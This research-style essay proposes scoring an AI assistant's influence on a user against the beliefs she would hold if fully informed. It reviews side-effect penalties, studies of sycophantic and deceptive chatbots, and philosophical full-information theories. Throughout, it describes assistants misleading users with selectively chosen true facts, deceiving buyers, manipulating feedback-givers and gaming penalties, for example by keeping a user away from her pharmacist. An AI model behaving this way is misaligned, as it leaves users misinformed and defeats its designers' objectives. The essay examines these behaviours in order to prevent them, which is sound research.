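# Judging AI influence against the beliefs a fully informed user would hold

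## Why a penalty on influence needs a baseline

In AI safety research, an influence penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers its score for changes it causes in a person's beliefs. AI assistants are the obvious candidate for one, because they can change what their users believe without anybody having planned it. But a penalty on every change would discourage teaching as well as lying. One remedy is to penalize only the distance between what the user believes and what she would believe if fully informed. This idea adapts methods from earlier work on robots and furniture.

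### Side effects in the physical world

Much of that work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a designer assigns a reward (a number) to each state of the world or each action, and a program called the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the agent will probably knock it over, because breaking it doesn't change the reward. Designers can subtract points for breaking the vase, but they can't do the same for every electrical socket, wall and other object the agent might meet. The paper therefore discusses a blanket penalty on "change to the environment", because the present state of things may already reflect what people want, so a random disturbance is more likely to do harm than good.

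A blanket penalty of this kind is a side-effect penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave it a form that, in simplified notation, looks like this:

total reward = r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the baseline, the state the designer compares it with. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β is a weight. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking them.

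The choice of baseline state, s′, therefore matters a great deal. The simplest baseline is the world as the agent found it, but this fails when anything other than the agent changes the world. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent with this baseline will resist every source of change, including other people. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would be an irreversible departure from the starting state.

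Suppose the designer instead compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The customer now gets his dinner, but this baseline creates another problem. In a second toy environment, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so the agent lifts the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. Doing nothing can still be a poor standard. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash.

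Lindner and colleagues also raised an objection that matters more for beliefs. An agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases will prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't correct this, because a high weight shuts the plant and a low one leaves the toxic reaction in place. The same penalty would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. Measuring the size of a change doesn't show whether the change is good. A designer can often ignore this problem when the agent might move furniture, because most rooms already suit the people in them, but most people's beliefs have more room for improvement.

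### From rooms to minds

An assistant rewarded for satisfying users is in roughly the same position with their beliefs as the robot is with the vase, because its objective doesn't account for what happens to those beliefs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect large effects. Assistants converse fluently, adapt to the individual user and seem to know a great deal, and people tend to accept claims from sources that seem knowledgeable. A badly designed system that learns from human feedback may even gain by manipulating the people who provide it.

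*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that forbidding false statements is enough. The user in its model updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but she takes the assistant's examples for a fair sample when the assistant has picked them to fit the hypothesis she already favours. As the examples accumulate, she grows more certain of that hypothesis, while a population of such users gets, on average, no nearer the truth. This can happen even when every example is true, as when an assistant quotes only genuine reports of patients who took two drugs together and came to no harm.

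A designer who cares about the outcome has to examine the beliefs themselves closely. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study of how people's views change after they read AI answers, argues for recording both the direction and the size of each change. Counting only who accepted the answer misses the person who becomes more confident in what she already thought.

Such records need a scale, so they express each belief as a credence, a degree of belief from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The user's credence is b0 before the assistant acts and b1 after.

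Suppose a user takes two medicines and gives credence 0.2 to the claim that they interact dangerously, while the evidence supports 0.95. The assistant tells her so, and she moves to 0.9. This helps her, possibly a lot. But suppose we apply the side-effect penalty in its simplest form, with her starting belief as the baseline and the absolute difference between credences as the distance. The assistant then receives a penalty of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If it had stayed silent, she would have remained at 0.2 and the penalty would have been zero. If it had falsely reassured her and lowered her credence to 0.05, the penalty would have been only 0.15.

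The alternative is to measure from b*, the credence she would hold if fully informed, which is 0.95 in this example. She began 0.75 away from b*, and after the warning she is 0.05 away.

| What the assistant does | Her credence afterwards | Distance from her starting belief (0.2) | Distance from the informed belief (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns her | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Says nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 |
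| Falsely reassures her | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Measured from where she started, the warning is the worst of these acts, and measured from b* it is the best. (Whether to charge for the distance itself or for changes in it is a further choice.)

Reducing the weight β does not fix a penalty on all change. Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 when the user leaves satisfied and 0 when it says nothing. Suppose also that the warning and the reassurance would satisfy her equally, since she cannot tell which is right. The warning then scores 1 − 0.7β and the reassurance 1 − 0.15β, so the reassurance scores higher at every positive β. Once β passes about 1.4, even silence scores higher than the warning. This is the same problem as in the chemical plant example. A designer could reward the warning for being correct, but that would also require a standard of informed belief.

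As in the sushi restaurant example, a penalty can give an assistant a reason to interfere. Suppose the user's pharmacist would warn her tomorrow. An assistant penalized for the distance of her belief from 0.2, whoever changes it, can reduce its penalty by keeping her away from the pharmacist. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) gave a similar warning about preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They applied side-effect penalties to recommender systems, the programs that choose which items to show a user, and noted that a system that blindly minimized distance from her initial preferences would try to keep them from changing.

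Attempts to measure deception provide some evidence that the direction of influence matters. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models talk to one another in four tasks, including one in which a seller describes a house to a buyer. An existing measure, "deceptive regret", tracks how far the buyer's beliefs move with each thing the seller says, but as the paper points out, it does not distinguish moves towards the truth from moves away from it. The paper's own measure, "belief misalignment", records how much further the buyer's beliefs are from the true features of the house at the end of the conversation than at the start. When 20 people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness, their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment and 0.738 with deceptive regret. The difference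 is small and comes from a small sample. It would probably be larger in conversations that consist mostly of honest instruction, where nearly all the movement is towards the truth, than in these tasks, which revolve around persuasion and bargaining.

### Compared with what?

The formula doesn't specify the baseline, and people choose different ones. The view at issue is that we should compare the user's beliefs with those she would hold if fully informed (the informed baseline). A rival view is that we should compare them with the beliefs she would have held without the assistant's influence (the uninfluenced baseline). In the medicine case, that baseline might be 0.2, or it might be whatever she would have learned from the leaflet in the box. Others use no target belief and judge the influence either by whether the user approves of it, before or after the event (the endorsement standard),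 or by the means, such as whether the assistant gave her reasons or played on her fears (the means-based standard).

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Is the standard determinate, so that "what she would believe if fully informed" picks out one set of beliefs?
- Is it neutral between people with different values?
- Can anyone estimate it, when there is no fully informed user to ask?
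- If the assistant makes the estimate, why should anybody trust it?

These look easy in the medicines example because there is evidence about drug interactions and the user presumably wants to stay well. They look much harder if she is asking whether to leave her church.

Published work on AI systems more often contains parts of the informed baseline than the whole. Carroll and colleagues probably come closest to stating it outright, though for preferences, not beliefs. They asked how a person's preferences would develop if she were "omniscient", with direct access to all content and the ability to process it, free of the small and biased selection a recommender shows her. They set this standard aside as impractical because nobody can collect data from such a person. They instead used an uninfluenced baseline, the preferences she would develop under a recommender that picks items at random,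 which they describe as an approximation to having no recommender.

For beliefs, *Assisted Perception* (2020) supplies one component, a target other than the user's starting point. Its assistant chooses what to show the user so that her beliefs about the state of the world match its own as closely as possible. The assistant's beliefs therefore serve as an estimated baseline, and a real system can only ever use an estimate of b*.

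*The Confidence Game* (2026), a mathematical model of people who delegate to AI systems, uses a fully informed user as a point of comparison for users who know less. This user knows the system's reporting rule and has correct beliefs about the population in the model. Knowing the rule alone does not always help, because a user who knows it but is mistaken about the population can do worse than a naive user who takes every report as truthful.

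Abdulhai and colleagues tested a similar idea by using their measure of belief misalignment as a penalty. They trained a model to sell a house while keeping the buyer's belief misalignment low. Its misalignment score was 0.11, against 0.49 for a comparable model with standard training. Its success at the task was also somewhat lower, at 0.40 against 0.53, though both figures varied widely between dialogues. The experiment used the truth as its baseline. In this game, that is the same as what a fully informed buyer would believe, because the house either has a garage or does not, and the seller knows which.

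Penalizing distance from the truth differs from penalizing distance from b* when the evidence is not conclusive. If b* is 0.95 for the user with the two medicines, then the combination is harmless in about one case in twenty like hers. In such a case, a penalty on distance from the truth would be 0.9, even though the assistant told her exactly what the evidence supported. The penalty on distance from b* would still be 0.05.

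## The case for measuring distance from informed beliefs

The best argument for measuring distance from b* is that an assistant can say nothing false and still leave its user badly wrong. The simplest alternative is to check the assistant's statements and penalize the false ones. This requires a way to tell true statements from false ones, but no account of what a fully informed person would think, and it would miss cases where true statements mislead the user.

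### True statements and false beliefs

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, sets out such a check in detail. It targets "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard is deliberately narrow, disregarding how any particular listener reacts and almost never requiring a system to disclose anything. The paper also says that a good system should avoid misleading people with true statements, but it treats that aim as too vague for a precise standard. This is sensible for a regulator, who needs rules that outsiders can check.

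An assistant can mislead a user without saying anything false. Suppose a user's credence that her two medicines are dangerous together is 0.2, while the evidence supports a credence, b*, of 0.95. If the assistant says nothing, she stays 0.75 away from b*. If it tells her that thousands of people take both, which may be true, her credence may well fall further, which would increase the distance. If it warns her and her credence rises to 0.9, the distance shrinks to 0.05. Measuring distance from b* therefore distinguishes teaching from misleading, even when the assistant misleads through true statements or silence.

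A chatbot that tells only the truth can still badly mislead a user who reasons perfectly, by selecting which truths to tell. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who starts with credence 0.5 in a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. Each piece favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random. A "factual sycophant" truthfully reports whichever piece best supports the opinion she just voiced. She updates her credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and assumes that the piece was picked at random.

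Suppose she voices a doubt about vaccines and the two items point in opposite directions. Anyone who saw both would stay at 0.5, because the items cancel out. The sycophant mentions only the unfavourable one, and her credence in the truth falls to 0.4. After twelve such rounds, she would be more than 99% sure of the falsehood despite having heard only true statements, while a reader of all 24 items would still be at 0.5.

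Real runs of the simulation vary more than this because her opinions and the evidence both depend partly on chance. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who at any point reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the count, but it still rose with the share of sycophantic replies, and the rise was already statistically significant when one reply in ten was sycophantic. The researchers then made the user suspicious, so she estimated the chatbot's sycophancy from its replies and gave them less weight the more sycophantic it seemed. Far fewer of these users became confident in the falsehood, but once a fifth of the replies were sycophantic, more did than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot restricted to the truth misled these suspicious users more often than one that could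 make things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

The simulated user has no other source of information, which makes her easier to mislead than most people. But the result for wary users still matters for the definition of b*, because a user can know that somebody is choosing the evidence without knowing what the missing evidence contains. A fully informed user would also have the missing evidence.

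Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a related kind of selection. Their chatbot draws its examples from the distribution that would hold if the user's guess were right. To see the problem, suppose the user with the medicines expects 60% of patients' reports to describe a bad reaction if the combination is dangerous, and 20% if it is harmless. Her credence that it is dangerous is 0.2. A report of a bad reaction would raise this to 0.43, and a report of no reaction would lower it to 0.11.

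An unbiased assistant passes on reports as they occur. If the danger is real, 60% of them are bad, so the first report raises her credence in the danger to about 0.30 on average, and further reports bring it closer to the truth. A sycophantic assistant first asks what she thinks. In the model, she states each hypothesis with a probability equal to her credence in it, so she answers "harmless" with probability 0.8 and "dangerous" with probability 0.2. The assistant then draws a report as if her answer were true. The probability of a bad report is now 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, which is how often she expected to see one. Her average credence in the danger afterwards is 0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.11, which is still 0.20.

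Batista and Griffiths proved that this holds in general. The sum that gives the probability of each example is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and the average credence doesn't change. This is true whether or not the medicines are dangerous, because the calculation doesn't use any facts about them. Each person's credence can still change, however. Five reports in a row of unharmed patients would lower the credence of a user who answers "harmless" from 0.2 to below 0.01.

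They tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants had to work out the rule behind sequences of three numbers, which was that all three are even. The first of three rounds began with 2-4-6, and the other two began with a sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, and one told to contradict it might offer 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the true rule.

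| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to be enthusiastic and make them feel clever, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The ordinary chatbot's users did about as badly as those whose chatbot was trying to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. The confirming sequences would have passed a check for truth. Penalizing all changes of belief would have worked even less well, because the random sequences would have been penalized most. They reduced people's confidence by far the most, but they also helped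 the most people find the rule.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots was not statistically significant, so the main evidence is the comparison with random sequences. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, against 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, and the people who left may have differed from those who stayed. Each confidence rating also refers to the guess a person held at the time, which may have changed between rounds. The experiment took about five minutes, and participants had little at stake.

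A larger experiment found that sycophantic advice can leave people better off. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 participants ten out of thirty decision tasks, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was plainly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings and narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 academics the researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen.

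A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought less of this benefit, so the flattery did have an effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that useful information outweighed it. That might also explain why their result differs from that of the number puzzle, where the sequences were almost all the information anyone got.

Their finding counts against the more alarming accounts of sycophancy, but it supports measuring beliefs, because a designer who graded the transcripts by their slant would have marked down conversations that helped people on balance. The finding doesn't show that everyone who moved away from an initial leaning was better informed, since some leanings are correct. The researchers could test this only on the tasks with correct answers, where they measured choices rather than credences.

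Content is also an unreliable guide because people misread it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, an experiment with 304 people, participants' beliefs sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the AI's answer, often because they had misunderstood which side it took. The study scored each movement as towards or away from the AI's position. That suits its purpose, but a designer couldn't use the score as a penalty, because a lesson and a deception that moved the user equally far would get the same score.

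### What "fully informed" could mean

So far we have taken the number b* as given. How to determine it depends on what "fully informed" means, which can be read in at least three ways.

On the omniscient reading, the informed user knows every relevant truth, so for a factual claim, b* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Philosophers who study the accuracy of beliefs use the same ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes several measures of inaccuracy, some of which are distances from an "omniscient credence function" that gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood.

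With this b*, a penalty on distance from informed belief is just a penalty on false belief. A standard way to measure how far one set of credences q is from another set p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over the possibilities x, and ln is the natural logarithm. Let p be the omniscient credences and q the user's, and let b be the credence she gives to whichever answer is true. The omniscient credence in the true answer is 1, so that term is ln(1/b). The omniscient credence in the false answer is 0, so that term drops out. What remains is

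D = −ln b

which is minus the logarithm of the credence she gives to the truth. If the medicines do interact, the penalty is 0.11 for a user at 0.9, 1.61 for one at 0.2 and 3.00 for one at 0.05. It has no upper limit as her credence in the truth approaches zero. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, which treats the same quantity with the sign reversed as a score, defends this severity by comparison with a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is then out of the game.

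The absolute difference between credences is easier to read than a logarithm, but it works badly on the omniscient reading. Suppose an assistant's evidence makes it 95% likely that the medicines interact in this user's case. If the user's credence is 0.95, her expected absolute distance from the truth is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. If she is certain that they interact, it is only 0.05. An assistant minimizing this distance would therefore talk her into more confidence than the evidence warrants. The Stanford entry gives another odd result. If exactly one of three diagnoses must be right, giving each a credence of 1/3 produces a total absolute distance of 4/3, while giving each a credence of 0, which is incoherent, produces a total of only 1.

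The logarithm avoids the push towards certainty. With the same evidence, the expected value of −ln b is 0.24 if she believes 0.99, 0.20 at 0.95, 0.22 at 0.90 and 1.54 at 0.20, with the minimum at exactly 0.95. Statisticians call a score "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she actually believes. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) reports that the logarithm is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It also reports that the expected extra penalty for believing q when the right probabilities are p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which accounts for the differences between the numbers above.

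This makes the choice between truth and evidence matter less than it first appears. An assistant that has the evidence behind b* = 0.95 but can't see the truth has the same best target under either standard. The standards differ only in the penalties they assign in particular cases.

Even the logarithm would give a perfect score to someone who was certain of every claim and also of its denial, because it counts only the credence that a person gives to truths. The formula assumes that a person's credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, but real users' credences may not.

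The omniscient reading also involves a philosophical commitment. It fits with veritism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes as the view that accuracy is the only thing of final value in a belief. Suppose a user's horoscope makes her certain that the medicines interact, and she happens to be right. On the omniscient reading, her belief needs no improvement. Many people would say that her belief ought to match her evidence, and that the assistant ought to care whether it does. A penalty on false beliefs is also hard to apply when the truth is disputed or changes. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, defines deception as manipulation that induces false beliefs, but concedes that the truth of many claims is in dispute or has changed over time.

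The evidential reading requires only that the informed user know a stated body of evidence, such as everything in a hospital's interaction database, and b* is the credence that this evidence supports. *Truthful AI* contains an early version, suggesting that a user who fears a misleading explanation could ask the system whether she would change her mind significantly after a day of independent research. A day's research is far from omniscience, but someone could do it and compare the result with the system's answer.

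The drawback is that somebody has to choose the evidence. If the stated evidence is only the leaflet in the box, and the leaflet doesn't mention the other medicine, b* might be close to 0.2, and an assistant that said nothing would look blameless. Even with well-chosen evidence, b* will sometimes be a range if Epistemic Permissivism is right. Permissivism denies the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational set of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes the dispute.

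On the idealized reading, the informed user also reasons well and grasps the facts vividly. Good reasoning seems necessary, because someone could read every study of the two medicines and still draw the wrong conclusion, perhaps by ignoring how rare a side effect was. If b* were whatever she would conclude after that reading, it would contain her mistakes. The need for vividness is more doubtful. It probably affects her credence less than her actions, since she can be 95% sure that a combination is dangerous without any real sense of what internal bleeding is like. An assistant that used photographs to give her that sense would be hard to distinguish from one that was trying to frighten her.

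For factual questions like this one, the most usable standard is probably the evidential reading plus competent reasoning, which gives the 0.95 in the medicine example.

### Three ways to charge for the distance

A designer who has settled on b* still has to decide what to charge for. Let D0 be the distance between the user's credence and b* before the assistant acts, and D1 the distance afterwards. With the weight β as before, three natural choices are:

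- level penalty: β · D1
- change penalty: β · (D1 − D0)
- clipped penalty: β · max(D1 − D0, 0)

The level penalty applies to whatever distance remains. The change penalty applies to any increase in distance and becomes a reward for any decrease. The clipped penalty also applies to increases but gives no reward for decreases. In the medicine example, D0 is 0.75. The penalties below use absolute distance and β = 1, and negative figures are rewards.

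| What the assistant does | Level | Change | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns her (credence 0.90) | 0.05 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Says nothing (0.20) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsely reassures her (0.05) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each figure in the change column is the corresponding level figure minus 0.75, and nothing the assistant does can alter where she started. The two penalties therefore give the assistant the same reasons to act, and it should prefer the warning to silence by 0.70 under either one.

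The same is true over a longer conversation if the designer penalises the change in distance at every turn and the distance itself only at the end. Suppose that the user moves from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9. Her distance from b* goes from 0.75 to 0.45 to 0.05. The changes of −0.30 and −0.40 add up to −0.70, as if she had moved in a single step, because the intermediate distance cancels. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential shaping, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates the general result. If each step's reward includes the change in some quantity that depends only on the state, the total depends on that quantity only at the beginning and the end. This cancellation prevents an assistant from gaining reward by misleading a user and then correcting her. But if the interaction never ends and the designer discounts later rewards in the usual way, the end term shrinks to zero,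 and the penalty then has no effect on which behaviour is best.

If the level is penalized at every turn instead, the total penalty grows with each turn that the user spends in error. The assistant then has a reason to correct her immediately, even if she only came to ask for a recipe. The level and change penalties also create different incentives if an assistant can choose its users. A level penalty gives it a reason to avoid a badly misinformed user, because she incurs a large penalty from the outset, while a change penalty gives it the most to gain from her.

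The bigger problem with both penalties is that they reward the assistant for bringing the user to a particular belief, when an influence penalty was meant to restrain it. Suppose the user is stubborn, and a fair summary of the studies moves her only from 0.2 to 0.6. A detailed account of one patient's death, true but unrepresentative, would move her to 0.93 if the assistant brought it up every evening. The level penalty is 0.35 for the summary and 0.02 for the repeated story, so an assistant minimizing the penalty would choose the story. If the estimate of b* is wrong, the assistant has just as much reason to persuade her of the wrong belief.

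The clipped penalty removes this reward. Krakovna and colleagues used the same method for side effects in the physical world. They measured how many states of the world an agent could still reach, and their "truncated difference" penalized lost options but not new ones, whereas an absolute difference would have penalized both. Applied to beliefs, the truncated version sets the penalty to zero for both the summary and the anecdotes. The penalty therefore no longer gives an assistant a reason to prefer the anecdotes, though it may still use them for other reasons.

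The clipped penalty is also zero for silence. This removes half of the proposal's appeal, because the assistant can now leave the user at 0.2 without penalty. How much this matters depends on how much reward the assistant loses by warning her. Suppose that the assistant earns 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for silence, and that a warning annoys the user so much that it earns −0.1. Under the level or change penalty, warning her scores higher than silence once β exceeds about 0.14. Under the clipped penalty, silence scores higher at every β. The clipped penalty still discourages lies and true statements that move her the wrong way, but it needs a larger β to do so. If the warning earns 0.5 and the false reassurance earns 1, the level and change penalties favour the warning once β exceeds about 0.6, while the clipped penalty favours it only above about 3.3.

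Applying the clipped penalty once, at the end of the conversation, avoids penalizing temporary confusion. A teacher sometimes has to make a student more confused before she understands, and a penalty at every turn would count the confusion but not the later understanding. Even then, the penalty misses cases where the assistant keeps the user from learning something. Suppose again that the user's pharmacist would warn her tomorrow, and the assistant keeps her away. Her credence stays at 0.2, so D1 equals D0 and the penalty is zero. To penalize this interference, the designer would have to replace D0 with the distance that would have remained without the assistant. If the pharmacist would have raised her credence to 0.9, that distance is 0.05 and the penalty becomes 0.70. The designer then has to estimate both what the user would believe if fully informed and what she would believe without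 the assistant's influence.

A compromise would be to penalize the assistant for the user's remaining ignorance only on questions she has raised, and to use the clipped penalty for everything else. The assistant would then have no incentive to answer a request for a recipe with a lecture about medicines. But if she asks about the medicines, it would still have an incentive to keep pressing her after she has heard the evidence and remained unconvinced.

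## What the proposal takes from theories of a person's good

Moral philosophers have long judged people's wants against what those people would want if they were better informed. They do this to explain what makes something good for a particular person, as opposed to morally right or good for everyone. A full-information theory identifies a person's good with what she would want if she were fully informed. This avoids a problem with the simplest explanation, that whatever she wants is good for her. If she mistakes a glass of petrol for gin, she may want to drink what is in the glass, even though it would be very bad for her.

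Loeb (1995), a critic of these theories, said they combine two intuitions. The first is that a person's good must connect with what moves her. If nothing she could learn about opera would make her want to hear one, it seems odd to insist that opera is good for her. The second is that informed motives are better than uninformed ones, as the petrol example suggests. A penalty on distance from informed beliefs relies mainly on the second intuition. The first still matters because a user may not care what a better-informed version of her would think.

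### Wanting with full information

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick considered a man who drinks champagne although he knows it will disagree with him. He foresees the consequences but doesn't feel them in advance, so they have too little effect on what he wants. People also desire things that disappoint them once they have them. Sidgwick concluded that the desirable is what someone would desire if he thought he could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. The emotional part of this forecast is an early version of the requirement that an informed person grasp the facts vividly.

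Sidgwick noticed that a lack of regret doesn't prove that someone chose well, because some ways of living change what people want. A man may live until his death as "a contented pig" and never wish for anything better. Sidgwick therefore placed the judgement at the moment of choice. On this formula, a man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realized them in his imagination. Because the formula uses what he would desire now, his later contentment doesn't count. Similarly, if an assistant slowly lowered its user's expectations, her satisfaction afterwards wouldn't show that it had done her any good.

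Sidgwick had reservations about his own formula. He thought it intelligible and noted that it involves only actual or hypothetical facts, with no separate judgement of value. But he found it closer to common sense to say that the desire for one's own good carries a command of reason, so that a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. A designer building the original formula into a machine could at least try to predict what a person would desire after learning certain facts, but to use the second version, he would first need a theory of what reason requires.

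Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) made the idea more like a procedure. In the passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, a desire is rational if it would survive, or arise from, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person confronts their desires with relevant information, judging the facts clearly and repeatedly. A desire that cannot survive this is irrational. Brandt's test is causal because it depends on how the facts would affect the desire, not on whether the desire deserves to survive.

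Rosati (1995) notes that Brandt required only available information, so his theory isn't quite a full-information theory. She regards the move to full information as natural, because the restriction to available information invites obvious objections. If nobody had yet discovered that two medicines interact fatally, a patient's desire to take both could pass Brandt's test. A designer has more reason than a philosopher to accept the restriction, because an assistant can't use undiscovered facts. "What the available information supports" is also close to the evidential reading of "fully informed", on which the informed user knows a stated body of evidence.

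Peter Railton gave the version that later writers discuss most in "Facts and Values" (1986). He held that a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue," if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances. The person must also be free of cognitive error and of lapses in instrumental rationality, the ability to choose effective means to his ends. Unlike Sidgwick and Brandt, Railton considered what the informed person would want his actual self to want, which may be quite different from what the informed person would want for himself.

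### Why the informed self becomes an advisor

A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, gives an example of how a fully informed person can lack desires that would be useful to an uninformed one. Someone wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts, so it would be good for her to look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. If her good is whatever her informed self would desire, then looking up the times isn't part of her good.

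Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, gave this kind of mistake its name. Philosophers often define one thing by what would happen under some condition, and they go wrong if meeting the condition would change the thing they are defining. One of Shope's examples was aimed at Roderick Firth's account of when a statement is warranted for a person, meaning roughly that she is entitled to believe it. Shope described a woman who is awake and aware, has no pain and doesn't believe that she has any. Firth's account implied that the statement that she is in pain was still warranted for her, because of what would follow if its imagined conditions were met.

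Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, explained his answer using two versions of one man. A is the actual person, and A+ is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his environment. We ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's condition and circumstances. Railton wrote in a note that A+ presumably does not want more information for himself, because there is no more to be had. But A+ might still want to want more knowledge if he were in A's place.

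Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would further upset his stomach, and that plenty of clear fluids would soon help. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking them. He would still want Lonnie to want the fluids. Asking Lonnie-Plus what he wanted to drink himself wouldn't reveal this, because he isn't thirsty.

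An ideal advisor is a fully informed version of a person who considers what her actual self should want. Making the informed self an advisor solves the problem with the film times, but it may not remove the fallacy completely. Railton conceded that A+ might be psychologically unable to set his own situation aside when he thinks about A's. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes such a case. A's strongest desire is never to become stupider than he has been, and to die if he does. Information and better reasoning about means need not remove this desire, so A+ may share it. But A+ is far cleverer than A, so being in A's condition would be a terrible decline for him, and he would want to die. That is hardly good advice for A, who hasn't declined.

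Chappell discusses two repairs that grew out of suggestions by Elizabeth Harman. One is to settle what the desire is about before idealizing the person who has it. A's desire then means "no stupider than A" even when A+ holds it. The other is to have A+ suppose that he is, and always has been, in A's condition, and then ask what he wants on that supposition. He can use all his knowledge of the world, but he mustn't reason from "this is so" to "I know that this is so". For example, he may use his knowledge that a subject is fascinating to conclude that someone who has never heard of it should take a course in it. Chappell seems right that this gives A+ a coherent task, since people imagine being less informed whenever they explain something to a beginner.

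### The same step for beliefs

In *Moral Realism*, Railton credited Richard Jeffrey's writing on probability with giving him the idea of idealizing a person's wants, and he drew the parallel with an example from physics. When someone assigns a probability to a sample of uranium decaying at a certain rate, we can also ask what degree of belief would be rational for him if he were ideally informed about the laws of physics and the initial state of the sample. Railton called this degree of belief the "objectified subjective probability" of the event. For a single claim, it is the same as b*.

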